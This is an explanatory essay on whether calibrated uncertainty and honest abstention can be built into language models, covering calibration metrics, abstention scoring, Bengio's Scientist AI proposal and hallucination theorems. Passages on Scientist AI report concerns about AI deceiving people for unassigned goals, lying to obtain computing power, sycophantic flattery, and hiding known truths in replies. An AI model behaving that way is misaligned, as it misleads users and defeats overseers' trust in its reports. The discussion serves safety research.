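# Can calibrated uncertainty and honest abstention be built into a language model's architecture?

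## What calibration, abstention and "built in" mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text and writes by choosing among probable continuations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also confidently state plausible falsehoods, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, none replied that it didn't know. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

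Researchers disagree about how to get language models to say "I don't know" when they should. Some want to design this into the model from the start, as Yoshua Bengio does in his proposal for a "Scientist AI". Others expect it to come from better rewards in training, better tests or a separate check on the finished model. "Calibrated" and "built in" each have several uses, so the disagreement is hard to follow until these terms are defined.

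### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that at each point it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) writes what the model learns as P(Xₜ | X₍<ₜ₎), the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

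The network does not produce probabilities directly. For each token k in its vocabulary it computes a raw score zₖ, known as a logit, and a formula named the softmax converts the scores:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which are all positive and add up to one. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, since only the differences between scores affect the result. The softmax also assigns no probability to "none of these". A model that was never given a certain person's birthday still has to spread all its probability over the tokens it has, and it will put much of that on the words "I don't know" only if its training made them a likely continuation.

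Pretraining penalizes the model by −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that occurred, so confident errors are penalized most. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this loss is lowest, on average, exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model straight out of pretraining is called a base model, and base models are often well calibrated. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, on human preferences between answers or on rewards for correct answers. These later objectives don't necessarily preserve calibration.

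### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of being right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

When a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because whether a single answer is right or wrong isn't enough to establish that 70% was the correct confidence.

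Take a model that gives 100 answers. It attaches a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. To the other 40 it attaches 0.6 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The 40 are calibrated; the 60 are overconfident by ten percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

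ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a group of answers with similar confidence, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the group. For the example, the formula gives 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06. Real confidences take many values, so whoever runs the test has to choose the groups. Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. The choice affects the result because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same interval cancel out.

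ECE does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the 72 right and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 768 of them and the two tie in 960, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, which is fairly weak.

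A model can have a perfect ECE and still rank its answers no better than chance. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.72, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, and a user could not tell which answers to doubt. Replacing each 0.9 with 0.8 would also bring the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.62. Such corrections are easy to make. Histogram binning, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues review, sets each group's confidence to the group's accuracy on a set of answers with known results. Temperature scaling, the method they found most effective on the image and document classifiers of their day, divides all the logits by a single fitted number before the softmax. Both are post-hoc methods, which correct or check the outputs of a finished model without changing its weights. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence reliably separates its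 right answers from its wrong ones. Improving the ranking requires information about individual answers, which rescaling the confidence values without changing their order cannot add.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The example took the 0.9 and the 0.6 as given. There are several ways to get such a number from a language model, and they give different results. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultations. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use the consistency of repeated answers, and four use the confidence that the model states in words.

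Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence because they are the softmax outputs themselves, but they measure the probability of a particular wording. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, yet the probability is split between them. A long answer also scores lower than a short one simply because its probability is the product of more factors.

Sampling gets around part of this problem. The tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the agreement among the answers as the confidence. *Semantic entropy*, a method from 2023 that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two together when each entails the other. It then calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the probability is in one group and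 grows as the probability spreads across groups. If ten samples are all worded differently but nine mean the same thing, their entropy is 2.30 when counted as strings, the maximum for ten items, and about 0.33 when counted as meanings. Agreement can still be misleading, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it in every sample.

The third source is the confidence a model states when asked. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small post-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagree about which source is best: one found stated confidence better calibrated than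 sampled probabilities, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third favored agreement among samples. It also finds that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the source of confidence and the set of questions.

None of these numbers shows why the model is uncertain. A model asked several times to name a French city may answer Paris, Lyon and Nice, and be right every time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the subject itself, in this case a question with many acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The usual example is a forgotten birthday. Only epistemic uncertainty gives a model a reason to say that it doesn't know.

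The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone knows the full physical state of the coin, when the uncertainty is reclassified as missing knowledge. In their view, the distinction holds only within a chosen model of the situation and depends on what one can find out. Earlier work had classed the uncertainty from an ambiguous question as aleatoric because it comes from the input. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that asking the user what they meant would reduce this uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible.

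### Abstention and what it costs

Abstention has a broad and a narrow meaning. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it broadly as any refusal to answer, including refusal of harmful requests. Arguments about calibration concern the narrow meaning, which is declining to answer because the model lacks sufficient grounds. A model that won't explain how to build a weapon may know how to do it, so its refusal isn't necessarily abstention in the narrow sense.

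*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstention to the "reject option" of C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to classify, given the penalties for an error and for declining. Later work described this trade-off with two quantities, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the running example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 28% risk. Leaving the 40 doubtful questions blank lowers coverage to 60% and risk to 20% (12 errors in 60 answers).

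Coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) can each mislead badly when reported alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a second that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 4.95% of all questions correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. We can't tell from these figures which model abstains better, because the second might do as well as the first if it kept only its most confident 5%. A fair comparison would measure both models' risk at the same coverage.

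Whether the 40 blanks were a good idea depends on what an error costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded their 2026 article, propose stating that cost in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

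p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering beats a blank exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2; its formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 article.) The example then scores as follows under four thresholds:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | All 100 answered | The 40 left blank | All left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
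| 0 | 0 | 72 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | +12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | −87 | −20 | 0 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, where leaving questions blank can only lower the score. Blanks still lower the score at a threshold of 0.5, because answers with a 60% chance of being right are worth giving there. At 0.75, blanks raise the score. In the bottom row, overconfidence hurts the model's score. Its confidence of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so it answers the 60 questions, but its real success rate on them is 0.8, and it would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

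The same rule can be written with other scores. Kalai and colleagues also give a version that awards 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. At t = 0.75, the model in the example earns 72 points if it answers everything, 78 if it leaves the 40 blanks and 75 if it answers nothing, which is the same ordering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and cautions that the rule supplies an incentive but cannot ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

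*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) identifies three requirements for following such a rule: abstaining has to be an available reply, the model has to have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it has to compare that estimate with the threshold. An evaluation that reports only how often a model abstains cannot distinguish between these. In 12 versions of openly released models with 3 to 8 billion weights, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold.

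### Honesty, accuracy and a calibrated model that never abstains

Calibration is a property of a model's confidence scores and doesn't determine when the model abstains. If the example's 0.9 is corrected to 0.8, so that the ECE is zero, the model can still answer all 100 questions in the same tone and assert 28 falsehoods. If the confidence is only in the token probabilities, the user doesn't see it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models abstention as a separate step with its own threshold, estimated as the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Two models with identical confidences but different thresholds would behave quite differently.

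A model is epistemically honest when its replies assert, qualify or withhold claims in proportion to its grounds for them. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, stress that this differs from accuracy. A model can be right most of the time and still assert its guesses as firmly as its knowledge, and a model that is sometimes wrong can still flag each doubtful claim. In the running example, the 40 blanks lower accuracy from 72% to 48% but don't make the model less honest.

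Şenol and colleagues tried to measure the property with 3,000 questions whose answers a model could not be expected to know, such as questions about invented entities or events after its training data ends. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across the 14 models in their main analysis, although nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on a control test of reading facts from a supplied document. Models with more restraint (a larger share of replies that abstained or hedged) were not reliably better calibrated on the questions they did answer. Fourteen models are too few to settle how the two relate, and the study used the confidence that models stated. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that fixing one will fix the other.

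### Five places where uncertainty can enter

A developer can try to improve how a model handles its own ignorance at several stages. Wen and colleagues sort methods by whether they apply during pretraining, alignment (their word for post-training) or inference, when the finished model answers questions. They found no research on abstention in pretraining as of 2024 and only suggested directions, such as adding a term for abstaining to the training loss. This division leaves out changes to the network itself, so the table lists those separately.

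| Place | What changes | Built in, strict sense? | Built in, wide sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network structure | Layers, routing or random variables, such as weights that carry a range of values instead of one | Yes | Yes, if present before post-training |
| Output vocabulary | An added output unit, such as a token for "I don't know" | Yes | Yes, if present before post-training |
| Pretraining objective or data | A loss that allows for abstaining; text that includes reasons to abstain | No | Yes |
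| Post-training | Fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies; rewards that favour a blank over an error | No | No |
| Outside checks | Rescaled confidences; a threshold that withholds doubtful answers | No | No |

In the strict sense, "built in" means part of the architecture: the network's layers, routing, output units and random variables, regardless of the text it learns from. In the wide sense, it means anything present before post-training, whether it comes from the structure, objective or data. The vocabulary row shows why both senses are needed. Adding an output unit for "I don't know" changes the structure, but the unit isn't useful until the model is trained to use it, so this change nearly always comes with a change in one of the rows below.

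The wide sense of "built in" also includes properties that ordinary pretraining produces unintentionally, such as the calibration of many base models. This is a real sense of the term, but it is awkward for anyone who argues that honesty requires a new kind of network, because these calibrated models use existing architectures.

Conversely, developers can add a structural part after pretraining. Moon mentions an early case from 2022, in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues gave a language model a "value head", a small extra output trained to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. The value head counts as built in under the strict sense but not the wide one. Cases like this also blur the boundary between built-in parts and outside checks. Zhang and colleagues use a probe, a small predictor that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is correct.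 They count it as a check outside the model, although a probe and a value head can be almost identical mathematically. When an experiment uses either, knowing when and on what data it was fitted is more informative than knowing whether its inventors count it as part of the model.

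## The argument that honesty should be designed in

Anyone who wants to build honesty in before post-training has to explain why post-training can't supply it. The fullest attempt comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018, and his nonprofit, LawZero. He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. They worry mainly about AI systems that deceive people in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, and secondarily about confident falsehoods, but their remedy, if it worked, would deal with both. They call a system honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend on its data, its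 starting assumptions and the explanations it can represent, and never on the effects those answers would have.

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. Post-training rewards answers that please people or score well, so it can teach a model to sound doubtful without teaching it to track what it knows.
2. Later fine-tuning can remove whatever earlier fine-tuning added.
3. A property that comes from the design doesn't depend on those rewards.
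4. Developers should therefore design honesty in.

This is a reconstruction. Bengio's own case concentrates on the harm that rewards do and on the design that would avoid them.

### Rewards and the appearance of doubt

In a common form of post-training, people compare a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this rewards a reply for its effect on the person judging it. If the judges like modesty, the model learns to sound modest, whether or not it hedges on the claims it is most likely to get wrong. They cite sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or endorses beliefs that don't deserve it, as a present-day example of such misalignment. Moon's experiment is consistent with this objection, since permission to abstain changed the models' behavior a great deal and the stated threshold hardly changed it.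 However, the experiment didn't isolate post-training as the cause.

Developers choose the reward, however, and they could choose a better one. Kalai and colleagues base their whole remedy on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a more cautious version of a model drops in the rankings. They don't think a few extra hallucination tests will help while the benchmarks that determine a model's reputation still reward guessing. They want the owners of the main benchmarks to change the scoring and state in each question the penalty for a wrong answer.

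This remedy needs no new kind of network or pretraining. It also addresses the complaint about appearances, because under such marking a model scores better when it expresses doubt about its wrong answers than when it hedges at random. Moon tested only existing publicly released models, so the experiment doesn't show what training under the new marking would achieve. The harder problem may be social, because benchmark owners and the companies that compete on their tests would all have to accept lower scores for bold guessing.

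Defenders of a redesign can reply that grading a model's answers only works where the correct answer is known. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio stresses that most of the questions people care about, such as what other people actually want, have no recorded ground truth. A developer can penalize a wrong birthday but can't grade a judgment about someone's motives in the same way, so on such questions the model may answer in whatever style its graders liked.

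Bengio also objects more broadly to reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He once showed a meeting of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He argues that rewarding a system for the accuracy of its future predictions gives it a motive to interfere with the future. It could lie to obtain more computing power, or help make the world easier to predict. A fixed exam gives it no such opportunity, because nothing the model does can change the answer key. Bengio and colleagues forbid training signals that depend on the consequences of deployed answers, but their wording doesn't seem to exclude the marking that Kalai and colleagues want.

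### What later training can undo

A developer who has taught a model to abstain may well train it again, for instance to write better code, and the new training adjusts the same weights. The model can then lose the habit of abstaining unless the new examples or rewards also exercise it. Bengio describes a similar loss, of ability rather than honesty, in LawZero's early experiments. Most of the open-weight models (models whose weights are public) scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

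But pretraining adjusts the same weights, so a later stage can also overwrite what a model learned there. For example, there is evidence that post-training harms the calibration of base models. If fragility under further training is the problem, it affects every stage that is followed by another, including the one where LawZero wants to put honesty.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives a reason to think that early lessons are at least harder to remove. Its thought experiment is an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on it in the ordinary way would come to assert the sentence, and each further copy in the pretraining data would make later correction harder. Wiblin wasn't convinced when Bengio used a similar thought experiment, since current models mostly reject conspiracy theories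 that many people repeat. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories but said that models do absorb biases that most of the population shares.

Even if early lessons are harder to remove, they aren't permanent. Leaving out any later training that works against honesty would protect it. LawZero in effect proposes this for Scientist AI, which would have no training stage that rewards pleasing answers.

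### One claim on its way through Scientist AI

Suppose a company writes on its website that its new heater is safe. In pretraining, an ordinary model would learn to give those words a higher probability in similar contexts. Scientist AI would first rewrite the text as a record of who said what: "In March 2026 the company stated on its website that its heater is safe." That record is true even if the heater is unsafe. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion contextualization. They reserve a separate, factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Nearly everything else people have written becomes a "communication act" with its source, venue and date.

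The record doesn't establish whether the heater is safe, so a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain why the record says what it does. If the record contains a claim, the Explainer must include that claim in its proposals. Here it would propose "the heater is safe", and perhaps also "the company found no fault in its tests" and "the company badly needs the sales". These statements are latent variables, meaning that nobody has observed whether they are true and the system has to infer it.

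A neural network called the Predictor then gives each statement a probability. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior assumptions with the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n training records and P₀ is the prior, which favors explanations with short descriptions. Suppose that 80% of heaters like this one are safe, and that companies describe 99% of their safe heaters and 90% of their unsafe ones as safe. The company's statement then raises the posterior probability that the heater is safe only from 0.80 to 0.81. Suppose a laboratory then records that the heater overheated in a test, which happens to 5% of safe heaters and 60% of unsafe ones. The probability falls to about 0.27. A thousand websites that copied the company's statement would add almost no evidence,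 because a single source explains them all.

Scientist AI would express doubt as a probability, such as 0.27. Bengio and colleagues also describe a version with two thresholds that returns "True" near 1, "False" near 0 and "Unknown" in between. An "Unknown" doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge, because a fair coin and an untested heater could both get 0.5. Bengio says the system will also put a confidence interval around each probability. In the paper, these intervals measure how far the network's answer may be from the exact posterior. They reflect limited computation, while a lack of evidence shows only in the probability itself.

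Bengio and colleagues also require that no training signal reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of the consequences of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. If customers like to hear that the heater is safe, or the company sues whenever the answer is no, neither fact may influence which version of the Predictor the developers keep. The developers may not even choose among saved versions by how accurate they prove after release. They can add later events to the data for a future training run, as ordinary records. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

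The last stage is a deployment layer that releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of some specified harm with and without the answer's release. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, the layer returns "no prediction". For example, if an answer would raise the probability of a fire from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The layer might block an answer about how to disable the heater's overheating cutoff, but it would normally release the answer of 0.27 to the question of whether the heater is safe.

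"No prediction" is therefore closer to refusing a harmful request than to abstaining for lack of grounds, because the rule depends on predicted harm and the underlying Predictor always outputs a number. Bengio and colleagues do call it abstention, and they recommend withholding more answers in safety-critical uses where the Predictor's errors may be large. Uncertainty also affects the rule indirectly. When a question has both an innocent and a dangerous reading, the dangerous one raises the estimated harm.

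### What the design leaves to training

The premise that designed-in honesty doesn't depend on rewards is true of the target posterior, which is the same whether or not anyone likes it. But a trained network only approximates that posterior, and most of the difficulties come from the approximation.

Bengio and colleagues define precisely the overconfidence they want to exclude. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of certainty while the posterior is more than ρ away from certainty. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that the share of questions on which the Predictor fails approaches zero as training continues, assuming that its answers converge to the posterior on the questions put to it. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and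 the posterior, and convergence makes such gaps increasingly rare. The guarantee therefore depends on whether real training converges, which only experiments can establish.

Convergence seems most doubtful in subjects without verified facts. Bengio expects the Predictor to learn the factual form from mathematics, programs and scientific measurements, then apply it to psychology or politics, where the records consist almost entirely of what people said. Forcing the Explainer to consider whether each claim is true gives the network practice in these subjects, but no verified answers to check itself against. Wiblin said he could imagine this generalizing well or failing completely. Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would lack confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

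"I don't know" is the right answer in that situation, but Bengio's reply assumes that the network would give it. A network can instead be confidently wrong about unfamiliar material, and Bengio and colleagues accept that overconfident answers may remain on rare kinds of question. The marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues has the same weakness, since its effect must carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them.

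Another worry is that the network might hold beliefs that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of uncovering such beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge". LawZero's partial solution is to express the latent variables in ordinary language, so that a user can ask about them directly, in the factual form. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs never expressed in words could stay hidden. Wiblin raised the possibility that current language models already represent what is true, because this helps them predict text, but distort it in their replies. Bengio agreed, and said that the models lack a language in which they can be asked about it. If he is right, the case for starting again is weaker, because a probe fitted to an existing model might recover some of the same information at much lower cost.

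The paper's central theorem concerns danger and says little about everyday calibration. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the deployment layer in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances. In their example, a monitor for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each misjudgment has a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure holds only if the misjudgments are independent, which the theorem doesn't assume and which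 is unlikely for errors by one network. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

The theorem doesn't cover one overconfident answer about a heater, because it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also excludes misuse by people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. The guarantees are relative to the posterior, not the truth. If the records contain too little about heaters, the posterior may be badly wrong about them, and a perfect Predictor would reproduce the error. The paper also gives only a list of requirements for contextualization, not a finished algorithm. This is a large gap because the proposal relies on sorting claims from facts across an entire pretraining corpus, although Bengio doubts that a small percentage of sorting errors would matter much.

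### Built in, but not into the network

None of these stages requires a new kind of neural network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". He added that Scientist AI's training does not depend on the network's architecture. LawZero would use transformers, the standard design for language models, or whatever else works best. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise credits two design choices, one in the data and one in the training.

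Scientist AI's honesty would be built in only in the wide sense. It would come from the objective and data used in the first stage of training, with an outside check added at deployment. The model would output a single probability that a statement is true instead of probabilities for the next token, but an ordinary network could do this with two output tokens, "true" and "false". The Explainer is a second trained component, which Bengio compares to the chains of thought that current models already write.

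The wide sense also depends on training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor doesn't begin as an existing language model. But Bengio also wants to try a cheaper alternative, in which LawZero would continue training a finished base model with the new objective and the converted data. He says this would lose the mathematical guarantees but would probably be fine anyway. The model's honesty would then come from fine-tuning, so it wouldn't count as built in under either sense. If this worked, it would be good for safety but would weaken the argument that honesty has to come first.

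### Does the conclusion follow?

Premise 1 is only that post-training *can* teach the appearance of doubt. To conclude that honesty should be designed in, one also has to believe that better rewards won't fix this, or that a redesign is worth doing even if they might. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him.

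Wiblin argued for patching existing systems with a hypothetical example. If the current course carries a 50% risk of disaster, and fixing its worst faults would cut this to 10%, then the fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk and a perfect redesign could remove only ten more. He also estimated that running Scientist AI as an equally capable monitor beside a company's existing model would take about twice the computing power, and Bengio agreed that this was roughly right. Bengio answered the argument for patching by saying that the two approaches aren't exclusive, and that developing his would take a fraction of what companies now spend. This is a good reason to fund the research, but weaker support for the claim that honesty *should* be designed in, since it would justify funding almost any promising alternative.

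Wiblin also doubted Bengio's expectation that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because companies would then already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that Scientist AI would be more capable.

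There are no results yet. Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way in March 2026, and Bengio and colleagues left empirical validation to future research in their July paper. Neither account reports a trained prototype. When Wiblin suggested training a rough early version soon, Bengio said that this was exactly the plan. LawZero intends to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, and to compare each with an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data in the ordinary way. If the new models proved more honest and no less capable, that would be the first direct evidence for the design. To test the whole argument, LawZero would also need a third model, pretrained in the ordinary way and then post-trained with scoring that penalizes wrong answers more than unanswered questions.

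## What has been proved about calibration, guessing and honesty

Researchers have proved limits on what language models can do, so some parts of this dispute can be settled without waiting for LawZero's experiments. If a limit holds for every model trained to imitate text, a new kind of network won't remove it. Other limits depend on how people interpret a model's output or grade its answers, and a developer can avoid those without changing the network. Several of the proofs use "calibrated" and "honest" in special senses.

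### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to one another. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Someone who hasn't read the post can't work out its contents from other posts. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can check a sum it has never seen.

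Most of the proof's assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in reality. The proof assumes that every training document is true, states at most one arbitrary fact, and comes independently from a source that never changes. It also assumes that false statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is regularity, which means that after training, all the statements the model hasn't seen are equally likely to be true.

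Calibration in this proof means imitating the frequencies of real text. A model is calibrated if the statements it writes with probability z occur, on average, with frequency z in real text.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that is stated nowhere else in the data. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the person's birthday no longer appeared anywhere. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will give a person's birthday that the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

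A calibrated model has to write unseen birthdays about as often as real text does, so they make up about 20% of its birthday statements. It could move probability from unseen statements to memorized ones only by giving both the same probability, and there are so many possible unseen statements that very little can move this way. The model has no way to distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. If it picks a random date for each unfamiliar person, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

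Kalai and Vempala's general bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the learning algorithm:

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. For lunches the last two terms are tiny. But for birthdays there are only 364 falsehoods per fact, so the third term is about 0.82 and the bound falls below zero. Birthdays also violate regularity, because a person whose birthday is in the data can't have another one. The 20% figure is only an intuition until a later theorem, described below, gives a better formula.

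The bound can't be much higher than the share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that, in the birthday example, would repeat memorized facts 80% of the time and make up new statements the other 20%. It is very nearly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false. The program holds a complete list of what it has seen, so it has the information needed to flag the statements it makes up. It still makes up birthdays 20% of the time because its source produces unseen ones at that rate.

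Because the proof uses only the probabilities of statements, it applies to transformers and to any design that might replace them. A better design might still remove errors that the proof doesn't make unavoidable. For example, most titles of books and articles appear many times in the training data, so the statistics don't force a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references, and a different architecture or learning algorithm might fix this. The statistics also don't force a model to make up a fact when its prompt already contains it.

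A model can also have a low pretraining loss without hallucinating often. Kalai and Vempala imagine changing a model so that it writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Fewer than 1% of its outputs are then false, yet its loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, per document, which is small relative to the total loss on a long document. Its hallucination rate can fall below the bound for calibrated models because it is badly miscalibrated.

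Later work supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the numerical relation varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they used the bound only qualitatively. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports simulations confirming that hallucination changes with the novelty of the training set as Kalai and Vempala predicted. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the theory depends heavily on regularity, the requirement that unseen facts have equal expected probabilities. Without it, the error term grows with the training set, and the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is large enough.

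### Writing valid text and recognizing it

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. They prove that a model that would do badly at classifying statements as valid or invalid must also make errors when it writes statements.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the classification test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can take this test if the tester counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the share of items that the model misjudges, then

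error rate when writing ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total probability that the training text gives to the same statements. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and assumes nothing about the model.

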